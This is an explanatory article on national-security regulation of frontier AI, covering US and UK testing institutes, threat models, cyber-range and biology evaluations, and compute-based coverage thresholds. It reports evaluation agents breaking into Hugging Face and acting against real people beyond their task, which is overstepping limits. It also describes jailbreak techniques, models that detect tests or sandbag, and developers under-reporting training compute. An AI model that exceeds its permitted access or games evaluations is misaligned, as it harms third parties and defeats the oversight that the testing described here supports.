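# Regulating AI for National Security: Risk Assessment, Influence over Developers and the Tools of the State

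## Frontier AI, national security and who regulates

Since about 2023, governments have treated frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, as a matter of national security as well as commerce. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, build these models and sell access to them around the world. Regulating AI for national security covers government efforts to find out what the models could do in hostile hands and to change how companies build, guard and release them. Governments do some of this through law, but much of it, especially in the United States, through voluntary agreements, purchasing contracts and pressure.

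### From training to release

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In the first stage, the developer feeds text, computer code and images through the model on many thousands of specialised chips. The model predicts the next fragment of each passage, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on worked examples, ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. The developer does not enter a list of abilities at any stage. A model that has learned to find and repair faults in software has also learned much of what an intruder needs, and the developer finds out how much by testing it afterwards.

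Producing a model's weights takes a data centre and a great deal of money, but copying them takes only storage drives and a network connection. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so developers have to decide how widely to share them. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and customers send requests over the internet. The provider can watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. It can also limit access for a time to chosen partners, such as companies that run power grids or banks, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and adapt it, and nobody can recall the copies.

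Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user may present the request as fiction or split it into parts that each look harmless. The provider of a hosted model can block a jailbreak for every customer at once. When someone downloads an open-weight model, the developer's filters and account checks no longer apply, and a user with modest resources can train the refusals away.

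Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak if a model recognises that a question is risky but answers it anyway. Scale AI, which supplies developers with training data and tests, worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, to write 600 deliberately ambiguous chemistry questions that either an honest chemist or a poisoner might ask. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models mostly answered even when they had rated a question as potentially dual-use, meaning open to both good and bad uses, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Their answers were right about half the time, rising to about two-thirds for the best models. These are Scale's own figures for its own product, and refusing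 is not always the right response to a question that a student might ask.

### Product safety, model security and national security

In public debate, "safety" covers several different worries. One is product safety, which concerns the harm a model does to users and bystanders in ordinary use. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that an AI agent, a model that carries out a chain of actions without step-by-step instructions, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The tip was a nuisance, perhaps a serious one for whoever it concerned, but it did not threaten national security.

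Model security means protecting a model from theft and sabotage. It fails if a foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights, even if the model itself works perfectly. General Paul Nakasone raised the risk of theft when he announced the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency he then headed. Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* reports him saying that foreign actors must not be able to steal American AI capabilities.

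National security here mainly concerns the harm a model could help someone do to a country. The usual example is a model that helps an untrained person make a chemical weapon.

In practice the three overlap. A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model has, in effect, a private open-weight model without filters, so a lapse in model security can quickly become a national-security problem. Officials also stretch the terms. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the British technology secretary, listed fraud and child sexual abuse as security risks alongside chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. Calling a problem a security risk helps determine which officials handle it and how much they tell the public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, complained to the Associated Press that the Trump administration was framing model safety as a matter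 for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

### An unusual position for a state

The US government needs a developer's permission to test a hosted frontier model, whereas the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards. CAISI examines American companies' models under voluntary agreements, and the companies know much that outside tests can't reveal: what went into the training data, how earlier versions behaved, what their own staff found and how hard they looked. Private evaluation firms are in no better position. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted these firms' work, but developers can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press pointed out.

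CAISI's budget widens the gap. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a paper from the Federation of American Scientists, argued that no federal institution combines the flexibility, scale and technical depth that the work demands. The federation was arguing for a new laboratory, so it could be expected to find fault with existing institutions, but CAISI's budget gives the complaint some support. More money would not settle how to test AI systems, however. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how AI agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act, even when the task is booking a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking went through can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

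Another problem is that the same model helps both attackers and defenders. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compared frontier models with sensors, lasers and avionics. These are dual-use goods, meaning they have civilian and military uses, and they fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among supplier countries on export controls. The comparison is fair but limited, because a single answer from a model can be dual-use in a way that a shipment of lasers is not. A description of a flaw in a hospital's software helps whoever reads it first, whether that is the hospital's technicians or a gang of extortionists. If the government holds such a model back, it withholds the description from both, and a foreign developer may still supply the gang a few months later.

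The government is also a customer of AI developers. On 5 June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, President Trump instructed the national security agencies to work with industry and make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. A large buyer can ask for things that an agency without statutory authority cannot. But it also comes to rely on its suppliers, and officials who want a model for their own analysts have a reason to be lenient with the company that makes it. Exempting defence from civilian rules does not separate the government's roles as buyer and regulator. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* argued that civilian rules affect defence despite such exemptions, because they shape the commercial market from which armed forces buy their tools.

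### From safety to security, 2023 to 2026

American policy has changed direction more than once in three years. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which by the Atlantic Council's count gave federal agencies 110 tasks, and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute followed in November. Because the order was not a statute, Trump could revoke it without Congress, and he did so on 20 January 2025. The British and American testing institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Kyle announced the UK's AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. On 3 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute CAISI and promised that its standards would no longer hold innovators back, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reported. In March 2026 NIST (2026), the standards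 institute that houses CAISI, still listed the adoption of American AI at home and abroad among the centre's focus areas, alongside secure deployment and competition with China. That spring, policy turned towards security review. By early June CAISI had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and on 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models with advanced cyber capabilities. On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) reported, so they will have the power to investigate these policies from January 2027.

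In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The change affects only vocabulary, including the names of several bodies. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the extracts in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* show that the order gives the new term the same meaning as the existing statutory definition of AI.

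### Who acts for the state

Security agencies know the most about foreign threats. The NSA's centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page describes its work as partnership with industry, universities and other government bodies. Its staff look for weaknesses in AI systems and promote good security practice. They also promote the adoption of AI in national security systems and among defence contractors, so one centre handles both adoption and security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, and Trump gave the Treasury the lead in a clearing house for information on AI-related vulnerabilities.

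CAISI is a technical tester. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its present name, though some assessments on the site still use the older, more familiar abbreviation. On that page, the centre undertakes to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also undertakes to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual duty for a neutral examiner. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. It therefore depends on companies for access to their models, except for open-weight models, which anyone can download. CAISI has assessed one of these from China, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026).

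The centre's independence has become uncertain. It had no permanent head in November 2026, and two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the same report, the centre had stopped publishing its research, but on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when a model helps. The White House has meanwhile set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The group has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

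The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading systems before their public release but does not license them. When the institute was new, the trade association techUK (2024) explained that its tests serve as early warnings and do not certify a model as safe. The UK government originally planned for the findings to inform later regulation, according to its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

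Other government bodies can compel companies by law. The US Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, also administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which can forbid a company to send certain chips or technology abroad without a licence. The department therefore holds one of the strongest instruments in the field, export controls, as well as the weakest, CAISI. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and the Commission can fine the companies that provide them. Legislatures can create and fund such powers and question the people who use them. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that the new Congress will hold hearings and issue subpoenas on chip exports, military use of AI, and CAISI's capacity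 and independence.

American states already have AI laws in force. California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois have since imitated, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. State attorneys general also pursue AI companies under older consumer-protection and privacy laws. The phrase "state regulator" is therefore ambiguous. In everyday American usage it means an official of one of the fifty states, such as the attorney general of Texas. In political theory, and in most other countries, it means any public authority that acts for the country, including the NSA and the AI Office. The wider meaning fits the subject as a whole, except in discussions of laws like SB 53, where the American meaning applies.

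"Regulation" also has narrower and broader meanings. The Atlantic Council noted that lawyers usually use it to mean government intervention in private affairs, or a legal rule that puts such intervention into effect, but chose a broader definition that includes voluntary codes. Under the lawyers' definition, the federal government does little to regulate frontier models apart from export controls, but under the broader one it has regulated them since 2023, mostly by asking developers to act voluntarily.

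## What counts as a national-security risk and how it is tested

People could misuse a frontier model in thousands of ways, and no government can test for all of them. Analysts narrow the list with a threat model, a short account of who might do harm, how skilled they are, what harm they intend and what the AI model would add to their efforts. For example, a threat model might describe a criminal gang with some technical knowledge that uses a hosted model to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. A threat model has to be specific enough for someone to design a test for it, so "AI could help terrorists" is too vague.

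Different threat models call for different tests. An untrained person needs explanations, and help when something goes wrong, so a tester would check whether beginners get further with the model than without it. A foreign intelligence service already employs experts, so it gains mostly if the model can work alone, quickly and on many targets at once. To test for that, a tester would leave the model to work unassisted. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure in the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile countries, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

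### Expected harm and marginal risk

A rough formula ties the parts of a threat model together:

Expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of attack once a year, and each success does $50 million of damage. These numbers, and those in the table, are invented.

| What the groups can use | Chance of success | Successes a year | Damage a year |
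|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1% | 2 | $100 million |
| A freely available rival model | 2.5% | 5 | $250 million |
| The new model | 3% | 6 | $300 million |

The new model's uplift over no AI at all is two percentage points, which triples the damage. But the groups can already reach a 2.5% success rate with the rival model, so the new model's marginal risk is only half a point, or one extra success and $50 million in damage a year. Both calculations are correct, but officials need the first to decide how much to spend on defence and the second to decide whether to hold back this model.

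Marginal risk can mislead if officials look at one release at a time. Ten successive models that each add half a percentage point would raise the chance of success from 1% to 6%, yet every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. The baseline also changes over time. In 2025, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by six to ten months. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that by December 2026 Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was citing a lag of four to six months. A hosted model's marginal risk is therefore greatest just after release and shrinks as open-weight models catch up, even though the total danger has grown by then.

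A model can also increase harm without improving anyone's chance of success. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the AI tools gave them no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. But the tools made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the invented example, groups that make three attempts a year instead of one do three times the damage, even if their chance of success stays at 1%. A test that measures only how often an attempt succeeds would not detect that increase.

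### Cyber attack

Cyber attack is the easiest of these dangers to measure, because testers can let a model attack an imitation network without hurting anyone. UK AISI first tested models through chat, then through capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

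Each exercise tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to chain together dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network for practice attacks. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It finished in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial controls. It got stuck in the office computers it had to get through first, so the testers learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

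In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Anthropic hadn't announced a new model in between, so a government's clearance of Mythos Preview covers only the version it tested.

The institute also estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take an expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The test tasks are nearly too short for this measure to be useful. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more,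 and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder range, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build Zero Energy, and the NCSC helped review its defences, which include endpoint protection (software that blocks suspicious activity on each computer) and encrypted or signed internal traffic. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberate path for an attacker to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed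 hypotheses about how the services worked, ran experiments to check them, and wrote or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges.

These ranges differ from real networks in important ways. The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection but no security team to notice and remove an intruder. The testers had also switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because it worked badly in their simulation. They also misconfigured a router, so the models could reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no passwords. The models' own cyber safeguards were off too. Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

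However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The evidence supports the claim that a late-2026 model with its safeguards off can take over a small, reasonably secure network that nobody is watching. The resulting national damage would depend on how many important networks are in that condition, which no test of a model can measure. The NCSC's own statistics aren't encouraging. It received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026 and counted 80 of them as nationally significant. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed years of neglect of basic protections.

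### Biological and chemical weapons

Far fewer people attempt biological or chemical attacks than cyber attacks, but a single success could kill a great many people. Testers can't let volunteers attempt real attacks, so they rely instead on exam questions, written plans that experts assess, and harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. The chemistry questions that Scale AI wrote with CAISI measure whether a model's answers are correct and whether it refuses, but not whether a beginner could use the answers.

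The results depend heavily on which substitute the testers choose. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports on a UK AISI study of plans for viral recovery (recreating a virus from scratch). Non-experts with AI models were almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan than those with only the internet, an uplift that looks alarming on this measure.

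It looks much smaller in the largest public trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet but no AI models, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen their answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through five laboratory tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructor or written procedure and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

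The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further through the intermediate steps of nearly every task. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean slightly lower success, to 2.62.

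This trial is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Many participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to assess, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer such errors, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But a real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and buy supplies, which the participants did not.

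The studies are compatible if a model helps a beginner more with planning than with the physical work. In that case, a government that relied only on written tests would overestimate the danger from a lone novice, but it might still underestimate the danger from a trained biologist, who can spot a wrong answer and already has the manual skills. The trial didn't test that case. It also measured how much AI models help compared with the internet alone, not how much a new model adds to older ones that anyone can download, so it can't supply the half-point figure in the invented example.

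### Loss of control over AI agents

Loss of control means that an AI agent acts outside its operators' instructions in ways they fail to prevent or stop. The threat models above involve intentional harm, but here the people responsible may have no hostile purpose. The damage may also affect a company or country that had nothing to do with the project.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The evaluation was meant to measure danger safely, and OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Loss of control had been a mostly theoretical concern, but this incident had a real victim.

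UK AISI had its own incident the same month. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the institute began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The testers had given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October the institute had tightened its control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and resumed most of the paused tests.

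Neither incident shows how often agents would stray in ordinary use. In the British case, the testers had removed safeguards that customers can't remove and had given the agents hacking tasks, which often involve crossing boundaries. But even a low rate matters when companies run agents on a large scale. If, hypothetically, one run in 10,000 went badly wrong, a company that made a million runs a month would have about 100 incidents in that time, but a test of a few dozen runs would probably find none.

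Testers need evidence of both a model's abilities and its inclinations. Evidence of ability shows, for example, whether a model could copy itself to another computer and keep running there. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found rapid improvement in the skills this would require. The institute says it had by then studied more than 30 frontier systems. Evidence of inclination shows how often a model that could do such a thing would do it unprompted. A high score on self-replication tasks is no evidence that a model will copy itself, because it may have the ability and never use it.

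### What a test result can prove

Small samples limit all of these tests. If a model succeeds in three of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate, meaning the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 7% to 65%. Six successes in 10 give a range of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in more than a third of such comparisons. The evidence that the newer version was better comes partly from Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed to finish. The Zero Energy results are much firmer, since 12 successes in 12 runs put the true rate above about 74%, at least under that test's conditions.

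Failures are harder to interpret, and they matter more to an official who wants to know whether a model is safe. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still have about a 5% chance of failing ten runs in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% standard, ten failures out of ten can't exclude success rates up to about 26%. (This is a one-sided limit; the two-sided method behind the figures above gives about 31%.) To exclude a rate of 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, that would cost about $50,000 for one model on one range. This is affordable, but the tester would have to repeat it for every new version.

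Statistics of this kind account only for chance. A test can also understate what a model can do because the tester fails to bring it out, a problem known as under-elicitation. UK AISI encountered this after limiting each of its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable across years. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under the limit but solved it every time without the limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the institute's first two ranges. It found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time the computing budget grew by the same multiple, with no observed plateau. An attacker with more money or better software around the model could therefore do better than the testers did. For this reason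 the institute called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported.

However, the result is a lower bound only for the network tested. Testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability, which makes it look weaker than it is. A test network without defenders has the opposite effect, making the model look more dangerous than it would be against a company that has them. Nobody knows the size of either error, so testers can't assume that they cancel out.

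Models may also recognise tests. A simulated network has no real employees, its files are oddly tidy, and the goal set for the model reads like an exam question. The model's training data includes many descriptions of such tests. If it behaves more cautiously when it detects these signs, testers will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. It could also perform below its true ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A good score is still strong evidence of ability, since a model can't fake a break-in that it is unable to carry out. A poor score or a spotless record of good behaviour is less reliable evidence.

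Making tests more realistic can also make them more dangerous. In July, UK AISI gave its agents access to the open internet because an attacker would have it, and the agents acted against real people. It ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protected the public but made the test less realistic.

A simpler problem is that a model may have learned the answers to a test. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments therefore need their own tests, with questions no model has seen. CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, is the obvious body to hold them in the United States. Its work covers cyber attack, biology and chemistry, and includes both Chinese open-weight models and American hosted ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with developers in May. Digital Policy Alert's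 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that, under these agreements, developers may supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

Outsiders can't judge how good most of this testing is. Keeping the questions secret is a sensible precaution, but CAISI has also stopped publishing its results, and in August members of Congress began asking why, the Associated Press reported. Readers of UK AISI's results can see the number of runs, the budget and the misconfigured router, and give the headline result less weight accordingly. They can't do this for CAISI's tests if they are told only that a model has been tested.

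### Acting before harm is demonstrated

Tests can neither prove nor rule out that a model will cause a disaster, so governments have to decide how much evidence they need before they act. Sceptics say governments should wait for signs of real harm. They often cite Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered dangerous enough to justify an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. In its account of the debate, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that GPT-5.5 then matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

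The biology trial gives the sceptics a better argument. Before it began, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27% of participants with AI models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. A government that had restricted models because of those forecasts would have acted on an uplift that the trial did not find.

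Restrictions also take a useful tool away from defenders. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to search the government's own public code for flaws. *When AI leaves the lab*, the government's account of the project, points out that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities. This is a reason both to doubt alarming scores and to let defenders find out what the models can do for them.

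Those who favour early action reply that waiting also carries risks, and that the quiet after GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the public version had safeguards and attackers need time to adapt to new tools. The rise in AI-assisted attacks reported by the NCSC came a few months later, and in November one of them appeared to hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits. The government has not said which tools the attackers used, and the investigation continues. These events weaken the claim that nothing happened, but they do not vindicate the warnings about any particular model.

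The argument about timing is the stronger part of their case. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time the institute used the test. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, a government that waits for serious harm from a hosted model before it starts preparing may have little time left before anyone can download a similar one. Haigh expects open models with Astra's cyber skills during 2027. Before then, organisations need time to repair flaws and replace old systems that nobody can patch.

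Forecasters expected too much of AI models in the biology laboratory, while progress in cyber attack was faster than UK AISI expected. A policy of always being cautious or always waiting would have been wrong in one of these fields. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence. Companies that call their models safe and officials who call them a threat should both have to provide such evidence.

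In the invented example, the new model's marginal risk was $50 million a year, so holding it back for six months would avert about $25 million of damage. The delay would be worthwhile if it cost honest users and defenders $10 million, but not if it cost them $100 million. The result could change for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because even a small rise in the chance of success would then add a great deal of expected harm. It also matters whether officials can correct a mistake. They can end a six-month delay after two months if new tests are reassuring, but they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Weak evidence may justify a short delay or limited early access for defenders, but a permanent ban needs much stronger evidence than a score on a simulated network.

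## Deciding which models are covered

A rule about frontier models needs a trigger, the condition that determines which models it covers. Developers release far more models than any government could examine, and most are harmless. A duty that Google could easily meet could also stop a university group from publishing. Even a voluntary scheme needs a trigger, because officials have to decide which developers to approach.

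Lawmakers have used four triggers for coverage, often in combination: the amount of computation used to train a model, the abilities it shows in tests, the developer's size, and an official's decision.

| Trigger | Who can know the answer | When | How a developer can stay outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and, roughly, the owner of the data centre | Before training starts | Reach the same ability with less training, or under-report |
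| Tested capability | Whoever runs a good test | After training, and again after each change | Withhold the model, or leave a weak test to understate it |
| Developer's size | The company's accountants | After the end of the year | Live on investors' money instead of sales |
| Official designation | Nobody, until the official decides | Whenever the official acts | Escape notice, or lobby |

### Counting the computation

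Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set their line at 10^26, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. For an ordinary large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an approximation:

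Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is nearly ten times the EU's line but 4% short of the American one.

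The Commission's other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. For 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips that run for 90 days at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the result is again about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. A company that rents out the chips could do this calculation without seeing the model. The developer has to book the chips in advance, so it can do the calculation before training begins, and the Commission expects notice within two weeks of when the developer can foresee crossing the threshold. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases, so keeping a model in-house may not avoid the duty.

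Compute estimates may not show which side of a threshold a model falls on when it is close. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. For an estimate of 9.6 × 10^25, that margin runs from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, which spans the American threshold. Officials also depend on developers to report honestly. The regimes compared in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) all relied on self-reported figures, and none had an independent technical way to check them.

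### Training after the main run

The formula describes a single long training run on a fixed body of text, but recent models gain much of their ability later. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens the approaches that worked. California's SB 53 includes this later training in the count (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The 400-billion-parameter model can use only 4 × 10^24 more operations before it reaches the American threshold. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so slightly more than 5 trillion tokens of practice attempts would put it over the threshold, even without counting the computation needed to learn from them.

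Lawmakers have to choose which later work counts, and their choices leave gaps. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the computation used to write private training text, including text it discards. It doesn't count safety tests, failed experiments or, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model that a small model learns to imitate. The small model can therefore acquire much of the parent's ability without the parent's computation being added to its total. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 does not, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

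None of the thresholds surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) takes account of computing power used after training, even though UK AISI found that models got further through its simulated attacks when it let them use more of it.

### A fixed line and a moving frontier

Researchers also keep reducing the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Ability that took 10^26 operations would then take 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 10^25 after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). By then a developer could match the models that American states now regulate with a tenth of the computation, and would have no obligations under those states' frontier laws. Estimates of the real rate differ widely. The tenfold reduction would take 3.3 years if efficiency doubled each year, but only one year if it rose tenfold.

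Developers' spending has the opposite effect. The computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

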